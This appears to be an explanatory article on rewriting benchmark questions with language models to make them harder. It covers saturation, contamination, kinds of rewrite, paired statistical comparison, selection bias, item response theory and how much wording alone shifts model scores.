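# Rewriting Test Questions with Language Models to Make Them Harder: The Main Strategies and What Each Does to Difficulty

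## Why old test questions are rewritten, and the kinds of rewrite

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark that separated strong models from weak ones in 2023 may be almost useless for comparing the leading models in 2026, because they all get nearly every question right. An evaluator can write a new test, but it is usually cheaper to have a language model rewrite the old questions into harder ones.

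Rewrites range from swapping a few words to changing what the solver must find. Some barely lower a strong model's score, and others lower scores only because the new question no longer makes sense.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates strong models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

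The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error (roughly, how much the gap would vary by chance on a test of that size). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The count of 29 includes every test with an index of 0.7 or above. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 99.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 98.2% for Claude Opus 4. The standard error of the gap was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

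Akhtar and colleagues calculate that standard error with the square root of the number of questions, not the number itself, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. If all 500 questions are counted, the standard error for MATH-500 falls to about 0.7 points and the index to roughly 0.14, which is "low" on their own scale, although the one-point gap would still fall inside the usual 95% margin. When they checked this choice, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, so the "nearly half" figure is uncertain. The index also ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench got 0.99 although its top models were bunched at around 79%, which looks more like models getting stuck at the same point than a solved test.

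Older tests were somewhat more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less often saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 tests were private.

These leaderboards featured models from 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, was then one of the tests that still separated the top models, with 11.4 points between first and fifth place. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis, listed it under "Legacy Evaluations", next to MATH-500 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. According to *BenchEvolver* (2026), frontier models pass over 99% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and average above 90% across all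 levels.

If a test is sound and models have mastered what it measures, 99% is the right score, and harder questions would measure something else. But a high average can hide errors that show up only when models answer several closely related versions of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 deliberately easy prompts, written in families of four, each based on one original. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every prompt in a family right. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, so the gap is probably smaller on purely written questions.

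### The cost of new questions

Writing new questions by hand is slow, and it gets slower as models improve because fewer people can write a question that a frontier model fails. Humanity's Last Exam took nearly 1,000 subject experts and a $500,000 prize pool, according to *EternalMath* (2026). *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that mathematicians took months to produce a few hundred problems for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In software, each task in the hand-built FrontierCode took over 40 hours of a maintainer's time, compared with 1.77 working hours per task for the automated pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026). The comparison gives an idea of how much labour a machine can take over, although that pipeline extracts tasks from recorded coding sessions rather than rewriting old questions, and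 the tasks may not be equally good.

Rewriting saves experts the work of inventing questions, but some labour remains. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), a model rewrites existing questions to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, and at least three human experts check each rewrite before it is added. An expert who would need days to devise a good problem may need far less time to judge one, particularly with the original alongside. Writing problems by hand doesn't guarantee quality either. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, yet a June 2026 update had to address errors in 42% of them.

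### Contamination

The other reason to distrust an old question is contamination, the presence of test questions, often with their answers, in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization.

The most direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models produced other questions from the same test, with the official answers, none of which had been in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched the original, ignoring capitals and spacing. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,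 and 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval. One of its copies preserved a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

The researchers then rescored each model with every leaked question marked wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The new score presumably understates ERNIE's ability, since it could have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the test also misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't recite. For instance, none of the four recited any MATH-500 questions, which is weak evidence that they never saw one.

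*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leakage from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains towards a test's style and format without using the questions themselves. Rewritten questions can expose both. When the same researchers ran two models on 89 familiar programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that five of six models recalled questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, almost verbatim, and that their accuracy shifted when the surface wording changed.

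How much contamination matters depends on whether the evaluator wants accurate scores or only a ranking. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) used stored answers from 47 public models to rank them on the original questions of four benchmarks and on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If every model has memorised about the same amount, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. In their simulation, rankings shifted noticeably when contamination gave some models an advantage of more than about 16 percentage points over others.

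The 47 models are from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which is now old. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and DeepSeek lost 1.5, which looks like the unevenness that Xiao and Cheng found to be rare, although the two studies measure it differently. An evaluator comparing base models in late 2026 should probably not assume that contamination cancels out between models.

### Where the practice came from

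Using a model to complicate questions through named operations goes back to Evol-Instruct, a method for making training data that *WizardLM* introduced in April 2023. ChatGPT rewrote simple instructions into more complex ones over several rounds. Five operations made an instruction more complex (adding constraints, deepening it, making it more concrete, adding reasoning steps, and complicating the input), and a sixth produced a new, rarer instruction in the same field. ChatGPT was told to make each rewrite only "a bit harder", and most rewrites could add no more than 10 to 20 words. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

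Evol-Instruct was designed to produce training data, in which every instruction needs a decent response to learn from. If ChatGPT's reply to a rewritten instruction was short and contained the word "sorry", the pipeline treated this as a sign that the model was struggling and discarded the instruction. Someone building a test wants to keep many of the questions a model struggles with, after checking that the questions themselves aren't flawed. Evol-Instruct also had no independent answer key, because the same model wrote both the rewritten instructions and the responses. Human experts had to design new rewriting operations for each field. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) tried to remove this need by having the model list its own ways of making an instruction more complex.

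### The terms, and one question to work on

A *seed question* is the existing question from which a rewrite starts. A *rewrite* is a new version of it, usually the work of a language model, and the model that writes it is the *generator*. The *answer key* is the answer against which an evaluator marks responses. One small seed question is enough to show every kind of rewrite:

> A workshop makes 12 chairs a day, works 5 days a week and sells each chair for $40. How much money does it take in over 3 weeks?

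Twelve chairs a day for 5 days is 60 a week, or 180 in 3 weeks, which bring in $7,200 at $40 each. The question is far too easy for a current benchmark, but this makes it a useful example because anyone can check in a few seconds whether a new version still has one right answer.

A question's difficulty depends on who is trying to answer it. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts at a question that are correct, for a given model or group of models. A *solver panel* is the fixed set of models whose failures decide whether a rewrite counts as hard. For example, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator and four other models as the panel, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5. It ignored any panel member that had already failed the seed question, since that model's failure on the rewrite would not show that the rewrite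 was harder.

The *accuracy drop* is a model's accuracy on the seed questions minus its accuracy on their rewrites, in percentage points. A drop can occur because the rewrites are harder or because the model can no longer recall the answers. *Discrimination* is how well a question separates stronger from weaker solvers; a question that every model passes or every model fails has none. Rewriting seems able to restore discrimination. *BenchEvolver* presents a set of 91 programming problems on which frontier models of 2026 scored from 27.5% to 62.6%, but the set also includes hard original problems, so the spread cannot be attributed to the rewrites alone.

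A *valid question* is clear and solvable, and its answer key is correct. *False difficulty* is a lower score caused by ambiguity, missing information or a wrong answer key. It is easy to produce by accident. Even the chair question depends on an unstated assumption that the workshop sells every chair it makes within the 3 weeks, and a rewrite that cast doubt on this would make careful solvers miss the question because it was unclear. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* warns that making problems longer or more complex often adds ambiguity faster than real challenge.

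### The six kinds of rewrite

The most useful way to sort rewrites is by whether they change the correct answer. An *answer-preserving rewrite* has the same correct answer as its seed. An *answer-changing rewrite* has a different one, so somebody must work out the new answer.

With an answer-preserving rewrite, the checker only has to confirm that the existing answer still follows from the new text. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on this, changing the input while holding the expected output fixed. It also describes how such a rewrite can fail. If the rewrite changes the fiscal period in a question about a company's accounts, models may well score lower, but the correct answer has probably changed too, so right answers are marked wrong under the old key. This seems to be the most dangerous case, because nobody works out a new key for a question whose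 answer was supposed to stay the same.

When a rewrite changes the answer, the old answer no longer applies, so someone has to solve the new question reliably. This is difficult if the question is meant to be too hard for the best models. *BenchEvolver* avoids this difficulty for programming problems by having the generator alter the reference solution first, run it to obtain the expected outputs, and only then write a question to fit. The method depends on a reference solution that can be run, which few other subjects have.

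| Kind of rewrite | What it changes | Must the answer key change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording, names, setting or order of the facts | No |
| New numbers | The quantities; the method stays the same | Yes |
| Distractors | Adds irrelevant information or tempting wrong options | No, though the correct option's letter may move |
| Extra steps | Adds work between the given facts and the answer, or joins questions together | Usually; not if the added work only leads to a figure that the seed stated outright |
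| Changed conditions | A rule or assumption on which the old method relied | Usually |
| Changed target | What the question asks for; the facts can stay the same | Yes |

Other researchers classify rewrites differently. *The Wording Effect* (2026) sorts them along four axes: linguistic (phrasing and style), referential (names, units and values), pragmatic (tone and framing) and structural (order, and added text that has no bearing on the answer). Most of these fall under rewording in the table, but the irrelevant text falls under distractors. Sayeedi and colleagues divide rewrites more finely, into eleven strategies that are all meant to preserve the answer. One makes a hard problem look as if it had an easy shortcut, and another adds true constraints that rule nothing out. Such schemes suit a study of how much wording alone can change a score. They mostly leave out rewrites that lengthen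 the chain of reasoning or set a new target, which change the solver's work and require the evaluator to establish a new answer key.

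## How to measure whether a rewrite is harder

The basic experiment gives the same models each seed question and its rewrite several times, then compares the results pair by pair. Everything except the question has to stay the same, because the set-up alone can change a score substantially. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles about the order of people in a line. Its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 97.7% when they changed its reasoning effort from "none" to "low". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, gave one model the same civics questions under two marking schemes and got 20.8% with one and 93.9% with the other. The schemes differed mainly in how the program extracted the answer from the response. A long rewrite could cause a similar drop without being harder if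 it led models to keep writing after giving the answer.

### Comparing in pairs

Suppose a model attempts 200 seed questions and their 200 rewrites once each, with these results:

| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 160 | 20 |
| Seed wrong | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy falls from 90% (180 of 200) to 84% (168 of 200), a drop of 6 points. To see how much of this could be chance, we can score each pair +1 if the model went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is 12/200, or 0.06. Its standard error is √((28/200 − 0.06²)/200), or about 0.026, where 28 is the number of pairs whose result changed. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1 to 11 points. The rewrites are probably harder for this model, but perhaps only slightly.

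If the evaluator treats the two scores as results from unrelated tests instead of pairing them by question, the interval for the drop widens to between −0.6 and 12.6 points, which includes zero. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being easy in both versions and others hard in both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable. Its formulas compare two models on the same questions, but they work equally well for one model on two versions. Another option is McNemar's test, which uses only the 28 pairs in which the model got exactly one version right. If rewriting had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time.

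A small net change in accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions, so it is worth reporting both how many went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. When Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5-mini 1,800 ordering puzzles and an equivalent version of each, the model scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the equivalents. But 278 pairs went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, so the result changed for about a third of the pairs. Some of these changes must be random variation, because two independent attempts at a question that a model solves 70% of the time will disagree 42% of the time. One attempt per version is therefore not enough to tell which individual puzzles became harder.

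Repeated attempts at each question reduce the noise in a model's average score, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, where pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More attempts can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a question the model usually solves may look like one it always solves.

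*evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating repeated attempts at the same question as independent makes the standard error too small. Treating several rewrites of one seed as independent has the same effect, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator should treat each seed and its rewrites as one cluster. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

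The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the drop. If 14% of pairs change, as in the table, detecting a true 6-point drop with 80% probability takes about 300 pairs, and detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,200. Claims about a single rewrite require many attempts at both the seed and the rewrite. If a model solves the seed 10 times out of 10 and the rewrite 7 times out of 10, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

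Testing six kinds of rewrite on four models involves 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them will look significant even if no rewrite has any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

Even a real drop in accuracy may have little to do with the change the evaluator meant to test, because every rewrite also alters the wording, and models sometimes change their answers for that reason alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. They recommend a control set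 of paraphrases that alter about as much text as the edit under study. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study with such controls, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. To show that a distractor or an extra step makes questions harder, an evaluator should therefore measure how much the accuracy drop exceeds the drop on plain paraphrases.

### The selection trap

Automated rewriting usually produces many versions of a question and keeps the ones that models fail. Suppose a model solves a question 9 times in 10, and a generator writes 20 rewordings that don't change its difficulty. The model has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of solving all 20, so it will fail at least one 88% of the time. An evaluator who keeps that version and counts the failure that selected it will record a solve rate of 0% by luck, even though the model would still have a 90% chance of solving it on a fresh attempt.

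Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, provide a way to estimate how much luck contributes to a model's failures on rewritten questions. Their system, MASTER, rewrites a question up to 15 times and stops when the target model fails. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model, failed a rewritten version of 62% of the GSM8K questions it had originally got right. When the researchers sampled the model the same number of times on the original questions, it failed at least once on 39% of them. They also gave it each failed rewrite five more times, and it solved them 54% of the time.

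The rewriting did make questions harder, but by much less than it appears from the headline figures. MASTER's "robustness accuracy" for this model is 31.9%, compared with 83.1% on the original questions, but it counts every rewrite the model failed as one it never solves. If the model instead passes 54% of those rewrites, as it did in the fresh attempts, its accuracy on the final versions could be as high as 60%. This comparison is rough because the rewriting runs used temperature 0 and the repeat runs used 0.6. The worst score over many rewordings is a legitimate measure of consistency, which the next section covers, but a poor measure of how hard a typical rewording is.

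The choice of seeds can cause the same problem. MASTER started only from questions that the model had answered correctly, and Sayeedi and colleagues counted only panel members that had solved the seed. In the table of 200 pairs, that rule would leave 180 seeds, and the model fails 20 of them after rewriting. The measured drop would be 11 points instead of 6, because the rule excludes the 8 pairs where the model failed the seed but solved the rewrite.

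Leaderboards have the opposite problem, since the model in first place probably had some good luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, into halves of 250 and compared the winner's score on one half with its score on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 1.96 points, which a statistical correction reduced to 0.18. The simplest correction for rewrites is to discard the attempts used to select them and score them on new attempts.

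Fresh attempts deal with luck, but a rewrite may still be hard only for the models that selected it. For that the evaluator needs models outside the solver panel. Huang and colleagues started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the one they had left out:

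| Model left out | All questions | Selected questions | Average of the six selecting models on the selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% |

For mid-ability models, the selected questions were about as hard as they were for the models that had selected them. The strongest model lost only 8.5 points. The questions were picked from a pool rather than rewritten, and the filter was mild, so if a search keeps only questions that every model gets wrong, their difficulty could carry over less well to other models. The questions also did not stay hard for long. The seven original models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the final set, but within about six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the public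 leaderboard had scored above 74.6%, and the best had reached 91.6%.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone, and its harsher filter produced a larger gap. The researchers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5%.

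The outside models should also come from different families. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a question set filtered against one model can be unfairly hard for others built from the same pretrained model. In two of its tests, filtering with the strongest models left every model scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions could change the ranking. Its models are far weaker than today's, but this kind of filtering is still common. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) kept the groups of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest, which puts those three at some disadvantage against models not used as filters.

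### Item response theory

Accuracy drops are hard to compare when models start from different levels. Drops from 98% to 92% and from 50% to 44% are both 6 points, but the first quadruples the number of mistakes and the second increases it by 12%.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts questions and solvers on a common scale. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

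P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the solver has a 50% chance. The larger a is, the more steeply that chance rises with ability.

Take a seed with a = 1 and b = 0, and a rewrite that raises b to 1.5:

| Solver | Seed (b = 0) | Rewrite (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 2) | 88% | 62% |
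| Weak (θ = 0) | 50% | 18% |

The same increase in difficulty lowers the strong solver's score by 26 points and the weak solver's by 32. The gap between them grows from 38 points to 44, so the rewrite separates them slightly better. If the rewrite also had a discrimination of 2, the strong solver would score 73% and the weak one 5%, a gap of 68 points. On this scale, the fall from 98% to 92% corresponds to an increase in difficulty of about 1.45, while the fall from 50% to 44% corresponds to an increase of only 0.24.

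A question's information measures how much an answer helps to estimate a solver's ability, and it equals a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the solver has a 50% chance. It falls to about 0.01 at either 99% or 1%, so a question that everyone fails is as uninformative as one that everyone passes. For the strong solver in the table, the rewrite raises the information from 0.105 to 0.235. An evaluator would need about 152 questions like the seed, or 68 like the rewrite, to estimate that solver's ability with a standard error of 0.25. For the weak solver, the rewrite is less informative than the seed.

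A high difficulty estimate (b) may only reflect false difficulty. The discrimination estimate (a) is a better warning sign of this. If a is negative, stronger solvers fail the question more often than weaker ones, and the question or its answer key probably has a fault.

To apply the theory to rewrites, an evaluator first needs to estimate the abilities of the models in the solver panel. For most of its tests, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and up to 32 attempts per question. It uses the simpler one-parameter version of the theory, in which every question has the same discrimination. To place a rewrite on the scale, the researchers keep the models' abilities fixed, run the models on the new question, and find the value of b that best fits the results. Unlike a raw failure rate, this value accounts for the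 tested models' abilities, so an evaluator can compare questions attempted by different models from the panel. RIDE, a rewriting system described in the section on automated search, also uses item response theory.

### How difficulty is spread over a test

A test needs questions at the difficulty levels where the models differ, not necessarily the hardest questions possible. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* rescaled the difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks so that each benchmark's easiest question was at 0 and its hardest at 1, then measured how far, on average, the questions would have to move to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks, including MATH-500 at 0.164. An even spread is only a default for evaluators who have no reason to care more about one level than another. But an uneven test gives extra weight to the levels where its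 questions cluster, which can change which of two models scores higher.

The researchers also looked for gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty scale with no questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, but a single gap covers 16.5% of its scale. In AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the five largest gaps cover half the scale. The researchers prove that if a model improves only at difficulty levels inside a gap, repeating the existing questions is not guaranteed to reveal the improvement, however many times they are repeated.

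The rewriting method BenchFill aims for the middle of the largest gap in difficulty. It picks existing questions near that difficulty, has MiniMax-M2.7 rewrite them, measures the rewrites on the panel, and starts the next round from the closest ones. Adding three new questions per test shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for a search with the same budget that did not home in on the target. The chosen questions missed their target difficulty by an average of 0.005. That average probably understates the error, because the search picks whichever candidate measured closest to the target, and some of the chosen questions would likely measure further away if the panel attempted them again.

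### Difficulty for models and for people

All of these measurements define difficulty by how often models fail. People may find quite different questions hard, and the evidence is mixed on whether models can write or recognise questions that are hard for people.

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues), one of the largest field studies of model-written questions, analysed the answers of 1,686 students in 91 American college classes in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote at least 20 questions for each course, then picked the ten it rated hardest. Students got about 60% of these right, compared with 39% of expert-written questions from an Advanced Placement statistics exam. On the ability scale, the model's questions were easier by 0.79 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.94). The two sets separated stronger from weaker students about equally well, with an average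 discrimination of 1.3 for the model's questions and 1.2 for the experts'. The comparison wasn't randomised, and only statistics classes took the expert questions.

Results were worse in a field test of fourth-grade questions in Polish for TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues mixed model-written questions with real ones and deliberately did almost no editing or selection. They used models available in summer 2024, and GPT-4o wrote the pilot questions. Multiple-choice mathematics questions were often too easy for the children, and open-ended science questions were often too hard. Some questions had low or negative discrimination, and some had no correct option or more than one. Better models and some human selection would presumably remove many of these faults.

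Stronger models do not seem to be better at judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label college-admission reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard, and compared the labels with the test's own difficulty levels. GPT-5.4 labelled under 5% of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. GPT-5 labelled none of them as hard, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% correctly. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as a weak student made it considerably better at identifying hard questions, but such role-play had mixed effects overall. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled questions, agreed with the test's levels better than any of the chat models.

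Having models take the test gives results similar to asking them how difficult it is. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had open models play classrooms of students and compared the results with data from American schools. Gemma predicted the real difficulties better than the Llama and Qwen models did, although it was weaker at mathematics. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of difficulty is often similar for models and humans, but that the similarity varies widely between subjects and tests. It also cites a study in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national exam in Brazil.

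A generator told to "make this harder for students" is therefore relying on a poor estimate of what students find hard, and the latest models' estimates may be the worst. The two school and college studies tested newly written questions, not rewrites, so they don't show whether rewriting an existing question makes it harder for people. Hou and colleagues, Sayeedi and colleagues, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* measured the difficulty of rewrites only for models, which is enough for ranking models. Showing that a rewrite is harder for people would require testing both versions on people, preferably with each person seeing only one version of any question, so that solving the original doesn't help them solve the rewrite.

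## Rewording the question without changing its answer

Rewording is the easiest kind of rewrite to make and check, because the facts, method and answer key stay the same. A rewording can be as small as an extra blank line or as large as a new story.

### The operations, from light to heavy

| Operation | What it does to the chair question |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "A workshop produces 12 chairs daily..." |
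| Tone | "Could you please work out how much..." |
| Persona | "You are a carpenter doing your accounts. Your workshop makes..." |
| Reordering | "How much does a workshop take in over 3 weeks if it sells chairs for $40 each and..." |
| New setting | The workshop becomes a pottery studio that sells vases |
| Quantities stated indirectly | "A dozen" replaces 12, and "$80 a pair" replaces $40 each |
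| Textbook names removed | Nothing to remove here, but "find a two-colouring of this graph" could become "seat the guests at two tables so that no two enemies share one" |

Several of these together produce a question that looks quite unlike the seed:

> A pottery studio fires its kiln once a day from Monday to Friday, and each firing yields a dozen vases. A gallery buys every vase, at $80 a pair. How much does the gallery pay the studio for the vases from three weeks of firing?

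Six pairs a day bring in $480, and 15 days of firing bring in $7,200, the same answer as before. In the new version, the gallery also buys everything the studio makes, a detail the seed didn't specify. Pricing by the pair adds a small calculation, so this rewording is close to the "extra steps" kind of rewrite.

A language model asked only to paraphrase a question tends to return a near-copy. To avoid this, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a different hint each time, such as reordering the clauses, compressing the text or adopting a casual tone. They discarded any candidate that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each remaining candidate kept the original meaning, and human annotators agreed with the result on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked.

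*The Wording Effect* used a stricter check, asking a model whether a reader who saw only the new text would reach the same answer as before. This should catch a rewording that reads smoothly but changes the problem, such as one that turns "8 days" into "72 hours".

### How far wording can move a score

*The Wording Effect*, published in August 2026, tested eight open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters) with 7 to 34 billion parameters. It used 500 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder multi-step mathematics problems. Mistral-Large wrote the rewordings and GPT-OSS-120B removed those that changed the answer, which left an average of about 20 per question. Each model answered the original and every rewording once, at temperature 0.

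| Model and test | Every wording right | Original wording right | At least one wording right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4, MATH-Hard | 15.2% | 58.8% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Over all 24 combinations of model and test, the gap between the strictest and the most generous score averaged 74.7 points.

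Strong models lost far more questions to rewording than they gained, while weak ones gained about as many as they lost, or more. This is mostly because strong models had more right answers to lose, though the researchers conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the original GSM8K questions right, so it could gain at most 6.6 points and could lose 93.4. It gained 5.8 and lost 55.2, which was 59% of its right answers, whereas Mistral-7B lost 94% of its own. On GSM8K, the stronger models generally kept a larger share of their right answers.

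Some rewordings made models fail much more often than others. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller explicit questions turned 48.9% of the models' right answers wrong. Recasting it as a programming exercise, with named variables and a quantity to compute, turned 41.2% of right answers wrong but also turned 21.6% of wrong answers right. Telling the problem as a story turned 27.9% of right answers wrong, and adding extra whitespace turned 11.7% wrong. Since whitespace can hardly make a problem harder, the 11.7% roughly indicates how often a right answer turns wrong even when the problem is no harder. The rewordings ranked similarly from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.77.

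Part of the most damaging operation's effect may be false difficulty. In one of the researchers' examples, a problem about four books on a shelf, the seed states that the third book is 5 mm thinner than the second. The reworded version, which the paper prints in abridged form, asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which would be correct if the full rewording never stated the difference. No person checked the rewordings. When the researchers used other models to write, check and mark them, the average share of questions lost fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, although the same tested models remained the most fragile.

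The selection trap also explains much of the range. With 20 rewordings and the original, a question counts as right only if the model gets all 21 versions right. A model that solved each version 95.5% of the time, independently, would get all 21 right on 38% of questions. Phi-4's fall from 93.4% to 38.2% is therefore compatible with a typical rewording being no harder than the original. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem, because every new wording is another chance for the model to make a mistake.

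To separate the effect of wording from chance, Faghih and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3 8B, up to 150 questions from each of three tests. Each question came in seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers differed more often between wordings than between repeated attempts at the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

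Wording therefore has an effect beyond chance, but the effect was modest. When the five attempts used five different wordings instead of one, the share of questions answered correctly every time was only 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. Using twenty wordings, including some much heavier rewrites, would presumably widen that gap, but even 11.3 points is far below the 55 that Phi-4 lost.

On a saturated test, counting a question as correct only if a model gets every wording right can help distinguish between models without making any single question harder. In their main experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave more than twenty models a median of 7 to 10 wordings of each question. Four of the models scored within 2.8 points of one another on the original GSM8K questions, but the share of questions they got right in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. Averaging over the wordings doesn't have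 this effect, because it ranks the models in almost the same order as the original scores.

The number of wordings affects the result, so an evaluator has to fix it in advance and report it. In *The Wording Effect*, one rewording per question found only 30% of the questions on which the full set produced a change, while five found 74% and ten found 93%. An evaluator who only wants a model's average over wordings needs far fewer wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that two wordings of half the questions, which take no more queries than a normal run, usually estimated that average about as precisely as a normal run estimates accuracy.

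### Disguising programming problems

Sayeedi and colleagues reworded problems much more heavily in P2NPCBench, an October 2026 benchmark of programming problems. Each of its 12 families contains two problems that look alike, but one is much harder for a computer to solve than the other.

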